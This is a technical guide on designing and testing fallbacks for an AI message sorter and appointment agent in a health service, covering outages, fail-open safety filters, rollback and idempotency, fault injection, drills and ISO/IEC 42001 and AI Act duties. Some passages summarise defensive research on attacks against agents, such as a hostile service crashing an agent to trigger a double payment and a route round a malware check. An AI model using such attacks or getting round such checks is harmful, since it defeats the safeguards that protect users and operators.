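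The health service cannot change its supplier's server, but it can limit its own retries and should send its backlog gradually when the model returns, to avoid overloading the server. Google had such an overload on 12 June 2025, after a policy update with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the program that checks requests to its cloud services, according to Google's report as quoted by Willison (2025). In one large region, the restarting copies of the program overloaded a database that they all used. Recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes, and the program lacked randomised backoff, according to a copy of the report posted by the booking-software company Ventrata.

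### Provider outages and shared dependencies

On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's API had errors over 6 hours 42 minutes. OpenAI (2026) attributed the errors to routine maintenance at an infrastructure provider. The provider's maintenance system included more network devices than intended and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of one region.

Service first recovered after about three and a half hours. The provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then started dropping legitimate traffic, which caused a second wave of errors. A sorter that returned to the model at the first sign of recovery might have had to switch away again. Without a working model for the whole period, it would have sent 670 messages to its fallback.

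Having a second supplier helps only if the two do not fail together. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages that overlapped in time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations:

- SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Some of its services were disrupted for about three and a half hours.
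- Anthropic, which makes Claude, blamed an infrastructure problem.
- OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted 34 minutes, and later had a second period of errors.

Nobody has confirmed a common cause, but SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies were relying on the same centre. According to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, some users suggested that people who lost Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT. However, OpenAI's routing error is enough to explain the first part of its outage.

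A smaller model from the same supplier is a weak backup because one fault can affect both. On 23 November 2026, a fault caused errors in Anthropic's large and small models for 78 minutes (IsAIDownNow, *Claude problems on 23 November 2026*, 2026). Moving work to another data centre can also cause problems. When a power failure hit a Google site serving London in October 2026, the work that moved elsewhere slowed services across the wider region (Google Cloud, 2026).

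Before relying on a second supplier, the health service should ask both companies which cloud regions and computing centres they use, as part of the contingency planning that NIST's Govern 6.2 covers. It should also check whether it reaches both models through the same gateway or internet connection, because a single fault there would cut off both.

### Why an alternate model needs its own tests

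A gateway can switch from one model to another by changing a name in the request. But instructions tested on the main model may produce different results on the alternate. The alternate might add an explanation to each label, which the format check would reject, or it might label fewer items as urgent.

Thresholds don't transfer between models either. If the service accepts its main model's labels when their probability is at least 0.8, the same cutoff may give a different error rate with another model, or the other supplier may not provide probabilities at all. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that even changing a single model's settings can ruin a calibrated threshold. The alternate therefore needs its own prompt, threshold and test results on past messages. Without these, sending every message to the nurses may be safer, at least while they can keep up. The alternate is also likely to make some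 of the same labelling mistakes as the main model, so it protects against outages better than against mistakes.

The switch must carry over any earlier messages that the label depends on. A patient who writes "it's worse today" may have described chest pain yesterday. Pandey and Singh (2026) simulated 750 mid-conversation failures in *ContinuityBench*. The alternate model used the earlier information correctly 99.2% of the time when their gateway forwarded the whole conversation, but almost never when it forwarded only the latest message.

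Pandey and Singh work for a company whose product forwards conversations this way. They deliberately programmed the other version to discard the history, so the comparison doesn't measure how often real gateways lose it. But it shows that a request can succeed by every usual technical measure even when the new model lacks the earlier conversation.

### When the safety filter is unavailable

Suppliers often run safety filters alongside a model to block harmful requests, harmful answers and messages written to manipulate the model. The filters can fail while the model keeps working, and two large providers let requests through when this happens. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered. The reply carries a success code, so the customer can detect the problem only by checking the reply for an error message.

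Google's Model Armor also fails open. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, requests continue unscreened if the filter is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Permission and quota problems still produce errors when the customer has set the filter to block. A customer who wants the system to fail closed has to build that behaviour themselves, for example by discarding any answer that arrives without a completed check.

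Failing open is the better choice for the message sorter. Suppose one message in 1,000 contains text intended to manipulate the model. If 200 messages arrive during a two-hour filter outage, there is about an 18% chance that at least one is manipulative. If so, the likely result is one message in the wrong queue. If the sorter fails closed, all 200 messages go to the nurses, creating the same backlog as a two-hour model outage, with about ten hazardous messages unread.

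This reasoning holds only if the sorter accepts nothing but the three labels and sends each message in a separate request, so that one message cannot affect another. If the service also used a model to write replies that were sent to patients without staff reading them first, those replies should fail closed. A harmful reply could injure someone, while a delayed one does little harm as long as staff still read the patient's message.

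A working content filter can also cause problems. Microsoft's filter covers violence, sexual content and self-harm, and returns an error when it blocks a request. In *Azure OpenAI content filter 400 errors*, a developer reports that the filter blocked users' questions about whether a vaccine caused autism, which unexpectedly triggered the application's fallback.

A patient's message describing an assault or suicidal thoughts could trigger the same filter and stay unsorted, even though it may be among the most urgent of the day. The sorter should move blocked messages to the urgent queue. It should also leave them out of the circuit breaker's count, because a blocked message does not mean the model has failed.

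### Saving a version that works

An alternate model doesn't help if the fault is in the health service's own instructions or settings. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into four categories, and one of them is model configuration failures. Recovering from such a failure requires a stored copy of everything that affects the label:

| Item to save | Why restoring the rest is not enough |
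|---|---|
| Weights, or the exact version name of a hosted model, with its settings | Another version may label the same message differently |
| Prompts, including examples | A small change in wording can move the line between urgent and routine |
| Retrieval index, if the sorter looks up local guidance | The model may receive outdated guidance, or none |
| Thresholds, with the messages used to set them | The sorter may accept labels that it used to leave to the nurses |
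| Preprocessing code, which might remove names or shorten messages | The model may receive text unlike the text in its tests |
| Labelled test messages and past results | Staff cannot check that the restored version works as before |

The *retrieval index* is a searchable store of documents, which a separate model usually converts into numbers. The service has to save that model's version too, because a different version may produce numbers that can't be compared with those in the index.

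All these items should share one version number. Suppose a technician changes the prompt on Monday and the threshold on Tuesday, and the labels go wrong on Wednesday. Restoring only the old prompt would pair it with the new threshold, a combination nobody has tested.

A customer of a hosted model can usually save everything except the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The customer can *pin* a version, which means requesting it by its exact name, but the supplier can still retire it. Requests for a retired version then fail, and retrying them does not help. Some suppliers instead send these requests to a newer version, which may change the labels without raising an error. In either case, the customer still has the old prompts and thresholds but cannot restore the old system from them.

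A model's retirement is easier to handle than an outage because suppliers normally announce the date. The service can run the replacement alongside the old version for several weeks and set new thresholds before it switches. It could also keep an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own computer. No supplier can withdraw that copy, but the service would have to maintain the machine and test the model like any other alternate.

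### Why stopping an agent halfway can be unsafe

The sorter only produces labels, so an interrupted request leaves nothing half done. An *agent* is a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. If the health service added an agent to move appointments, the agent could cancel the old appointment and then lose access to its model before booking the new one, leaving the patient with no appointment. Whatever design the service chooses, its stop mechanism should work even if the model does not follow an instruction to stop.

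A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the agent's state from which it can resume. It works well for the agent's own files and notes, but restoring it does not reverse a booking or payment in someone else's system. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. Bob's service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. If an operator restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, the agent can pay Bob again.

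One protection is to make the operation *idempotent*, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. For example, the program can attach a unique key to a payment so that the bank ignores a second request with the same key. Ordinary code should create and store the key, because a model that repeats the task may produce a different one.

After a timeout, the agent cannot tell whether its action happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts a blind retry, which can duplicate the action, with *reconciliation*, in which the agent treats the result as unknown until the outside service provides evidence. The record of completed actions must also survive when the agent is restored to an earlier checkpoint. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent and its environment together but keeps information from the abandoned attempt.

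If an action has gone through and the agent needs to go back, it can use a *compensating action*, such as a refund for a payment. Database engineers introduced this approach in 1987 under the name *saga*. Each step *T* has a compensating action *C*, and if step *k* fails, the program runs:

*C*ₖ₋₁, *C*ₖ₋₂, …, *C*₁

SagaLLM, one of the systems described in *POLAR* (2026), uses a language model to write these compensating actions when it plans the task. Recovery therefore depends on the same kind of component that may have caused the problem. A compensating action can also fail or come too late. A cancelled appointment can be rebooked only if nobody else has taken the slot, and sending a second text message doesn't erase the first.

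### Moving an appointment

Suppose a patient asks to move a blood pressure check from Thursday to 3pm today. The service can order the steps so that the patient always has an appointment:

| Step | The patient's position if the agent stops here | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save a checkpoint and a unique key for each later action | Thursday's appointment only | Start again |
| 2. Book 3pm today | Two appointments | Continue, or cancel 3pm |
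| 3. Ask a receptionist to approve the change | Two appointments | If nobody approves by 2pm, cancel 3pm |
| 4. Text the patient | Knows to come at 3pm; Thursday still booked | Go on to step 5 |
| 5. Cancel Thursday | The 3pm appointment only | None needed |

If the request in step 2 times out, the program checks whether the booking system has already used that key. If it has, the agent continues. If it hasn't, the agent sends the request again with the same key. If the booking system doesn't respond, the agent stops and alerts a receptionist, and the patient still has Thursday's appointment.

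Until the program sends the text message, it can undo everything by cancelling the 3pm booking. After that, it should continue with the remaining steps rather than undo earlier ones, because the patient may already be on the way. It therefore asks for the receptionist's approval just before sending the text. That approval also covers Thursday's cancellation, since another patient could take that slot within minutes. *POLAR* proposes showing the approver, before the agent acts, how to reverse the action, which would help the receptionist see what approval commits the service to.

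If the agent cannot tell whether the text went out, it should send it again, because two identical texts are only a nuisance, but a patient who receives none will miss the appointment. Sending the $500 payment twice is worse than not sending it, so the agent should wait for evidence of whether it went through before trying again. An outage between steps 4 and 5 wastes Thursday's slot until someone notices, which is acceptable for a blood pressure check but might not be for a scan with few available appointments.

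### How well agents recover in practice

Researchers have documented failures of agent recovery better than successes. *ACRFence* surveyed 12 widely used tools for building agents and found that none ensured an external action would happen exactly once. Users of these tools had reported repeated function calls, an action that ran again after approval, and an undo command that reversed the work of unrelated agents. Another study, summarised in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found five ways checkpoints and rollback fail across five such tools. It demonstrated failures including a double payment, the unauthorised forwarding of email, and a way round a malware check.

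These studies show that the faults exist but do not report how often they occur in ordinary use, and some of the attacks require a hostile outside service. There is less evidence that the newer recovery systems work. Planarian restores local files from a copy and runs compensating actions for remote changes. Its developers have tested it in experiments, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that recovery still depends on those compensating actions existing and succeeding.

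*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and storing information over long periods, concludes that researchers often claim agents can recover from faults but rarely demonstrate it. It recommends injecting faults such as half-completed writes and expired permissions, then measuring how often the agent recovers, how much work it loses and what recovery costs. A health service buying an appointment agent could ask the supplier for those three figures and the number of patients left without an appointment.

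## Testing that the fallback works

A supplier's test figures cover only the supplier's product. The health service's fallback also includes nurses, a rota, an alarm and an online form, so the service itself has to test the combination. It does this mainly through *fault injection*, the deliberate introduction of faults. ISO/IEC 42001's guidance allows for this method but does not require it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of AI agents that exchange messages, justifies the method on the grounds that many faults are too rare or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

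### From single parts to live service

The health service can test in five stages, and only the last affects patients:

1. Technicians test each detector alone. They block the connection to trigger the timeout, send the format check a label that does not exist, and leave an invented message unopened for 20 minutes to set off the unread-message alarm.
2. They test the switch by raising the alarm by hand while the model is working. New messages should stay in the nurse queue, and staff should receive the alert.
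3. Staff sort past messages by hand at the full rate of 100 an hour, for as long as the longest outage in the plan.
4. Technicians inject faults into a complete copy of the system, and time each one from the start of the fault until a nurse opens the affected message.
5. The service holds a drill during opening hours with the real inbox.

A short load test can make an unsustainable workload look manageable. Nurses who read 40 messages an hour finish a 15-minute test with 15 unread, which they can clear in under 25 minutes. If messages kept arriving at the same rate, they would have 120 unread after two hours.

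The fourth stage is necessary because parts that pass their own tests can still fail when they are used together. If the alert to staff uses the same network connection as the model, one broken cable stops both. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, calls for individual and integrated tests for this reason. At NATS, a test that only switched off the primary flight-plan program would probably have passed, because the secondary copy would have taken over. Engineers would have had to send the secondary copy the same plan that had stopped the primary to find the weakness.

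It also matters when a fault is injected. Tsai and Hariri activated their driving faults near checkpoints and restricted zones, where a wrong command could do the most damage. The equivalent test for the health service is to cut the connection when the nurse queue is already long.

### Faults to inject

| Fault | Expected response | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or corrupted input, such as an empty message or unreadable characters | The message stays in the nurse queue | Share of faulty messages that receive a label anyway |
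| Delayed response: technicians hold back each label for a minute | The sorter stops waiting after 30 seconds, and a late label does not move a message that a nurse has opened | Time until the sorter gives up; opened messages that move |
| Confident wrong output: technicians change "urgent" to "routine" and set a high probability | A plausibility rule catches some, and the unread-message alarm brings the rest to a nurse within 30 minutes | Wait until a nurse opens each altered message |
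| Unavailable safety filter | Sorting continues and the log marks each unscreened request, but no automatic reply goes out | Unscreened requests missing from the log; replies sent |
| Unannounced model change: technicians send requests to another version | Invented test messages or the label count raise an alarm | Messages sorted before the alarm |
| Loss of both the main and the alternate model | Messages stay with the nurses, staff receive an alert, and the form sends new patients to the telephone before the queue grows too long | Time until a nurse opens the first message; longest wait |

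Technicians should run the third test only on invented messages, since it deliberately hides urgent cases.

### What fault-injection studies have found

Studies of language-model agents suggest that confident wrong outputs deserve the most attention. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, placed a layer of software between six models and their tools. In each of 1,920 trials, the software either left the tool working or injected one fault, which made the tool time out, disappear, reject a renamed parameter, or return a plausible wrong value. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked. Adding an instruction to check every result made no clear difference in the two models that received it.

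A repair that works for one fault may not work for another. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool that records an agent's run, changes one tool response, and repeats the same fault after a developer tries a repair. On the weakest of five agents, automatic retries raised the pass rate for timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. With out-of-date data, the agent still passed only 3 or 4 in 10, because the tool reported no error to trigger a retry.

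Counting finished runs can hide how much faults harm an agent's work. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,350 trials with two open-weight models, a third of them with faults. The mix of faults came from problems reported in 1,774 open-source projects. Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, yet the smaller model still finished 95.6% of its faulty runs and the larger one 91.1%. The larger model withstood faults no better than the smaller one.

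Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reached a more favourable result with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They divided each model's accuracy under faults by its ordinary accuracy, and most models scored close to the maximum of 1. The types of fault may explain the difference between the two results, although the models and scoring also differed. Rabanser and colleagues injected technical faults, such as failed requests and authentication errors, with a probability of 20%. In Iannillo and colleagues' test, 91% of the faults were permanent, so retrying could not help, and 19% changed the content of an answer without producing an error. A health service that tests only brief, explicit errors could therefore get a reassuring score but learn little about how its system handles lasting or silent ones.

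Agents that act on other systems need a further test, in which a tool reports success but does nothing. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected this fault and three others into shopping and airline tasks. In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point, but the evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of them. A tester should record that timing, because an agent that ignores evidence needs a different repair from one that never looked for it.

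In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software around the moment it changed an outside record. With all safeguards on, none of 200 crashes and repeated requests caused a duplicate change, compared with 117 of 200 in simpler versions. When Xu removed only the step that checks the outside system after a crash, the software still made no duplicate changes, but it could not determine what had happened in any of 100 crashes. A test of the appointment agent should therefore count unresolved bookings as well as double ones. With all safeguards on, the software completed about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version.

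### Testing the chain from fault to safe state

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, tested a monitor and a fallback together on a robot arm controlled by a learned model. They introduced faults by rotating the model's movement commands or pushing the hand with a constant force, and called a run unsafe if the arm left a set workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot stopped and locked its brakes. Of 180 faulty runs, 83 became unsafe without the stop and 19 with it.

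Some of those 19 arms left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. A less sensitive alarm setting left 40 runs unsafe. The stop also did not help the robot complete more tasks; it completed 12 of the 180 without the stop and 10 with it. The monitor raised an alarm in 76% of the runs, so a test that measured only alarms would have missed both the remaining unsafe runs and the lack of improvement in task completion.

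Tests should also measure how close the system came to harm. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction, about half of them with false information about other vehicles. Hiding a vehicle from the car's software multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and delaying the information by 40 simulation cycles tripled them. A delay of 20 cycles had no clear effect on collisions, but it brought the nearest vehicle almost a metre closer on average. Similarly, a message that waits 29 minutes meets the health service's 30-minute limit, but unlike a five-minute wait, it warns that the system came close to missing that limit.

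### What a clean record proves

The calculation that gives the number of clean tests needed for the model's miss rate also works in reverse for the fallback. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

| Independent tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
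| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) observes that ten trials without a failure cannot distinguish an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests if none fail, 4,700 if one fails, and 6,300 if two fail. Testers have to set the number of tests in advance, or they may be tempted to stop as soon as the results look good.

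Repeating one scenario does not supply these tests. If the sorter handles a certain empty message correctly once, it will probably do so 100 times, and the other 99 results add almost nothing. Let *m* be the number of repetitions of each scenario and *ρ* the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The number of tests that the record is really worth is roughly:

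*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose a system completes 3,000 tests without a failure, but the tests are 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each. If *ρ*, the correlation between repetitions of the same scenario, is 0.1, the tests are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the failure rate could be as high as 1.1%, rather than 0.1%. If *ρ* is 1, they are equivalent to 30, and the failure rate could be almost 10%. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two computers, all from 24 constructed cases. Kraishan also used 24 tasks, but accounted for the repetition by grouping the results by task.

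The tests must also resemble real use. If a technician checks the alarm and corrects its settings before every drill, a clean record may be due as much to the technician's work as to the alarm's reliability.

Repeating the same faults is useful for comparing two versions of a system, because differences between the versions then do not depend on which faults each was tested on. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that manage networks, replays the same sequence of faults on each version and looks at the cases where only one version causes damage. The health service could do this before it accepts a new model.

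### Drills in live service

Software engineers call fault injection in a live system *chaos engineering*. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) gives the example of Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random to check that others replace them. Drills on the live system find problems that a copy may not have, such as an expired password, an outdated telephone number or a nurse who has left.

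In a *failover drill*, the health service could block its connection to both models for 20 minutes on a quiet afternoon. Staff would know the date but not the time. The plan allows them up to 10.5 minutes to start reading messages. Even if messages arrived at the full rate of 100 an hour, and all staff together read 80 an hour, about 21 would be waiting at the end of the drill, and the newest would wait about 16 minutes. A clinician would watch the queue throughout and reconnect the model if 30 messages were waiting.

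A *restoration drill* can test the backups without involving patients. Technicians rebuild the sorter on an empty machine from the stored prompts, thresholds, code and other files, then run the labelled test messages through it. They record how long this takes and how many labels differ from the saved results. Some labels may differ even when nothing is wrong. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63% of the time. Sorting one message involves far fewer steps, so the results should vary less, but technicians still need to measure how often the working version labels the same message differently on repeated runs.

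The objection to failover drills is that they expose real patients to a slower service, and to a fallback that might not work, on a day when nothing was wrong. This is a real cost. The reply is that an untested fallback carries an unknown risk, which patients meet during an outage when nobody can switch the model back on. If hidden faults arise at a rate of *λ* a year, and a drill every *T* years finds and repairs them, the fallback is out of order for a fraction of the time of about:

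*λT* / 2

If a fallback develops a hidden fault once every five years on average, it will be out of order about 10% of the time with yearly drills and less than 1% of the time with monthly drills. Drills reveal existing faults while staff are watching and can still reconnect the model.

The reply is convincing for the message sorter once the first four stages have gone well, but it is much weaker when a failed fallback could injure someone before anyone can step in, as on a public road. In such cases, engineers have to rely on simulators and closed tracks. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), for example, describes injecting camera and laser-sensor faults into an industrial driving system, then following up the findings with physical experiments. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through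 Chaos Engineering* (2025) proposes chaos engineering for groups of language-model agents, but there is little published evidence on how much live drills improve AI fallbacks.

### Measures to keep in service

The service should record six figures for every drill and every real activation:

| Measure | Definition | Limit for the message sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the fault to the alarm | 3.5 minutes for an outage |
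| Time to safe state | Time from the start of the fault until new messages stay with the nurses and staff are reading them | 10.5 minutes |
| Success rate of switching | Switches that reached the safe state in time, divided by all that should have | Investigate every failure |
| Backlog during fallback | Largest number of unread messages, and the longest wait | 30 minutes' wait |
| False activations | Switches to the fallback when the model was working properly | Few enough that staff still respond promptly |
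| Time since the last drill | Days since the last complete failover drill | One month, or less after a change to the model, the instructions or the rota |

Test reports should give the number of attempts alongside the success rate. If 11 of 12 switches to the fallback succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to almost 100%.

Frequent false activations mean that a detector is too sensitive to be useful. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) compares monitors that make a walking robot switch to a balancing program before it falls. One monitor triggered in more than 86% of harmless states, so the robot could hardly have walked. Managers should read the false-activation rate together with the detection delay, because a less sensitive detector has fewer false activations but usually raises the alarm later.

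In a drill, technicians know when the fault began, but in real use the average detection delay includes only the failures that someone noticed. A clinician should read a random sample of sorted messages every week. If the sample contains wrong labels that no detector caught, technicians can trace when the errors began and add that delay to the record.

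## Connecting a standard's clause to a running system

A clause in a management standard protects patients only if someone turns it into a rule that software or staff can follow and keeps that rule up to date. For example, ISO/IEC 42001's guidance suggests a plan for managing failures, while the message sorter needs a rule such as "after three failed heartbeat checks, alert the nurses". The chain from a clause to a working, maintained rule has nine links: the clause, the hazard, the safe state, the trigger and its threshold, the fallback, the test, the log record, the owner and the review.

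### The chain for the message sorter

The table follows two failures through the chain. The second column gives the general duty in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001, and the numbers in the other two columns come from the health service.

| Link | General duty | The model is unreachable | The model labels an urgent message routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | Prepare for failures and monitor performance | B.6.2.7, plan for managing failures | B.6.2.6, acceptable values for each performance measure |
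| Hazard | Assess consequences for individuals (6.1.2) | An urgent message waits more than 30 minutes for a first look | The same, because staff reach the routine queue hours later |
| Safe state | None stated | Within 10.5 minutes, new messages stay in the nurse queue and nurses are reading them | A person opens the message within 30 minutes of its arrival |
| Trigger and threshold | Monitor the system and its performance (A.6.2.6) | Three failed heartbeats in a row, at one a minute | Nobody has opened the message after 20 minutes |
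| Fallback | None stated | Nurses read 40 messages an hour, and the form sends new patients to the telephone once 17 are waiting | The duty nurse opens it within 10 minutes of the alarm |
| Test | Verify that the treatment works (8.3) | A 20-minute failover drill every month | Every month, ten invented urgent messages with a routine label |
| Log record | Log events while the system is in use (A.6.2.8) | Times of the last good reply, the alarm and the first message a nurse opened | Times of arrival, alarm and opening, with the label and model version |
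| Owner | Allocate roles according to need (A.3.2) | The duty manager, with a named deputy | The lead nurse, with a named deputy |
| Review | At planned intervals (9.3) | After every switch and drill, and every three months | A random sample of labels every week, and every three months |

The European standards will not supply the missing numbers. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard written to support the AI Act, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The 30 minutes is therefore a clinical judgement, and the service should record who made it and why.

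Software can enforce only some of the rows while a system runs, and *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives a test for choosing them. A duty is a good candidate if software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is exact, applying it takes little judgement, and a later correction would come too late. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, "purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval" meets these conditions. A rule that the agent should rank suppliers fairly does not, so Koch leaves it to careful design, audits and human review. The 20-minute alarm is like the spending limit, but whether a label was clinically right is more like fairness because only a clinician can judge it, so that column relies on a weekly sample.

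Koch also proposes writing each rule in seven parts: who acts, the action, what it affects, the conditions, the decision, the evidence and the owner. This makes it hard to leave out the owner or the evidence. But the list has no separate place for a time limit, a fallback or a test, so "escalate to a nurse" would be a complete entry even if no nurse was on duty.

### From a late switch to a new threshold

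It must also be possible to trace a failure in the logs back to the rule that allowed it, but an ordinary log does not record a switch that never happens. CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, addresses this by defining events to include expected changes that do not occur. The sorter could meet that definition by recording, every minute, the length of the nurse queue, the threshold in force and whether the form is open.

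Suppose the service loses both its main and its alternate model at 9am on a Monday, when messages arrive at 150 an hour. The nurses start after five minutes, well within the limit, with 12 messages waiting. Two and a half minutes later the queue reaches 17, and staff immediately start changing the form. The change takes three minutes, and by then 22 messages are waiting. Three patients wait longer than 30 minutes, one of them for 33 minutes.

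Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what should follow:

1. The duty manager finds the 33-minute wait in the log. It breaks the service's own limit, so it is a *nonconformity*, the standard's term for an unmet requirement.
2. A clinician checks on the three patients. This deals with the consequences but leaves the cause in place.
3. The manager finds the cause, which is that the threshold of 17 assumed 100 messages an hour.
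4. The manager looks for similar problems. The plan for a two-hour outage with the form open needs staff to read 80 messages an hour, and it makes the same assumption. At 150 an hour, they would have to read 120.
5. The service takes *corrective action*, which removes the cause. The threshold now depends on *r*, the number of messages arriving per hour: 20 − (*r* − 40)/20. This gives 17 at 100 an hour and 14 at 150, rounding down.
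6. Technicians replay Monday's messages on a copy of the system, and the longest wait falls to about 29 minutes.
7. The manager records the old and new thresholds with the test result, and senior managers see them at the next review.

The repeated test should also cover the slowest response the plan allows. If the nurses had taken the full 10.5 minutes to start, even a threshold of 14 would have left some patients waiting about 34 minutes. On busy mornings the form should therefore change automatically when the alarm sounds. The change would take effect 6.5 minutes into the outage, with 16 messages waiting, and the newest message would wait about 28 minutes.

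Clause 10.2 requires the service only to evaluate whether it needs to remove the cause. The service's managers could decide that one late morning a year is tolerable and still conform to the standard, if they had good reasons and kept a record.

### Supplier, provider and deployer

Suppose the health service buys the sorter from a software company, which builds it on another company's model. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the health service is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If the sorter is high-risk, information has to pass between them as follows:

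| From | To | Information | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Provider | Whatever information and technical access the provider needs to comply | Written agreement under Article 25 |
| Provider | Health service | Instructions for use, including the intended purpose, tested accuracy, known risks, human oversight, maintenance and how to collect logs | Article 13 |
| Health service | Provider | Relevant monitoring results, and any serious incident immediately | Article 26 |
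| Provider | Authorities | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days, or 10 after a death | Article 73 |
| Provider | Model supplier | A demand to correct a model that does not perform as intended | ISO/IEC 42001, B.10.3 |

None of the three can see the whole chain. The supplier knows when its servers fail, and the provider knows which version of the sorter is in use, but only the health service knows when a nurse opened a message. The provider has to monitor its system after sale, which it cannot do properly unless customers send it their waiting times. The European Union's Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk systems come under the Act.

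The incident rules do not cover near misses. A serious incident has to lead to harm, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, so the service would not have to report Monday's late switch if the three patients were unharmed. The provider could then sell a system with the same threshold to 50 other clinics without hearing about the problem. A contract can require customers to report every late switch.

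A company that makes both the model and the system reports serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, with exceptions that include medical devices. If the sorter counts as medical device software, most incidents fall under the medical device rules instead.

Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. Messages keep arriving after a suspension, so the instructions for use should explain how to turn the model off and how to run the inbox without it.

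ISO/IEC 42001 allows a provider to treat a risk by informing its customer, so that the customer can treat it. For example, a provider might warn that the sorter misses unusual descriptions of chest pain and advise staff to read every queue promptly. IEC 61508 ranks this kind of protection as the weakest, and it works only if the customer has enough staff to follow the advice.

Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. The draft logging standard ties the period to the harm. If the harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify it and trace its cause. Six months may be too short for a message sorter, because a delayed cancer diagnosis can take longer than that to be discovered.

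### When the supplier changes the model

A hosted model can change without anyone at the health service touching the sorter. Clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. Clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment when significant changes are proposed or occur. For the sorter, these clauses mean going back to every link that depended on the old model:

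| Change | Links to reopen |
|---|---|
| New model version | Hazards, confidence thresholds, nurses' workload, tests of labels |
| New prompt | Confidence thresholds, tests of labels |
| New timeout or number of retries | Outage trigger, failover drill |
| New rota | Fallback, owner, failover drill |
| More patients | Every limit that assumes 100 messages an hour |

The safe state stays the same in all five cases because a nurse can open a message whichever model is running. The unread-message alarm works as before, unless the new model labels so badly that the alarm sounds more often than staff can respond.

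Under the AI Act, a *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider that expects regular updates can therefore plan for them, for instance by setting limits in advance on how many urgent messages a new version may miss on a stored test set and how many it may leave to the nurses. An update that exceeds either limit should not go into use.

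The sorter can enforce part of this itself by comparing the version name in each reply with that of the tested version, and leaving the message with the nurses if the names differ. An unannounced update then has the same effect as an outage, which is disruptive but safe as long as the fallback can handle the load. The check will miss a change in the model's behaviour if the supplier keeps the same version name, so the service still needs its invented test messages and label counts.

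### What a certification audit examines

An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors follow the rules in ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The audit has two stages. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that in the first stage, auditors read documents such as the policies, the risk and impact assessment methods, and the statement of applicability. In the second stage, the full assessment, they check whether the organisation does what those documents describe. Surveillance audits follow, and later a re-certification.

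The audit team must be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system responsible. Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as records of how well its controls work. If the auditors need that material, the audit cannot go ahead without it.

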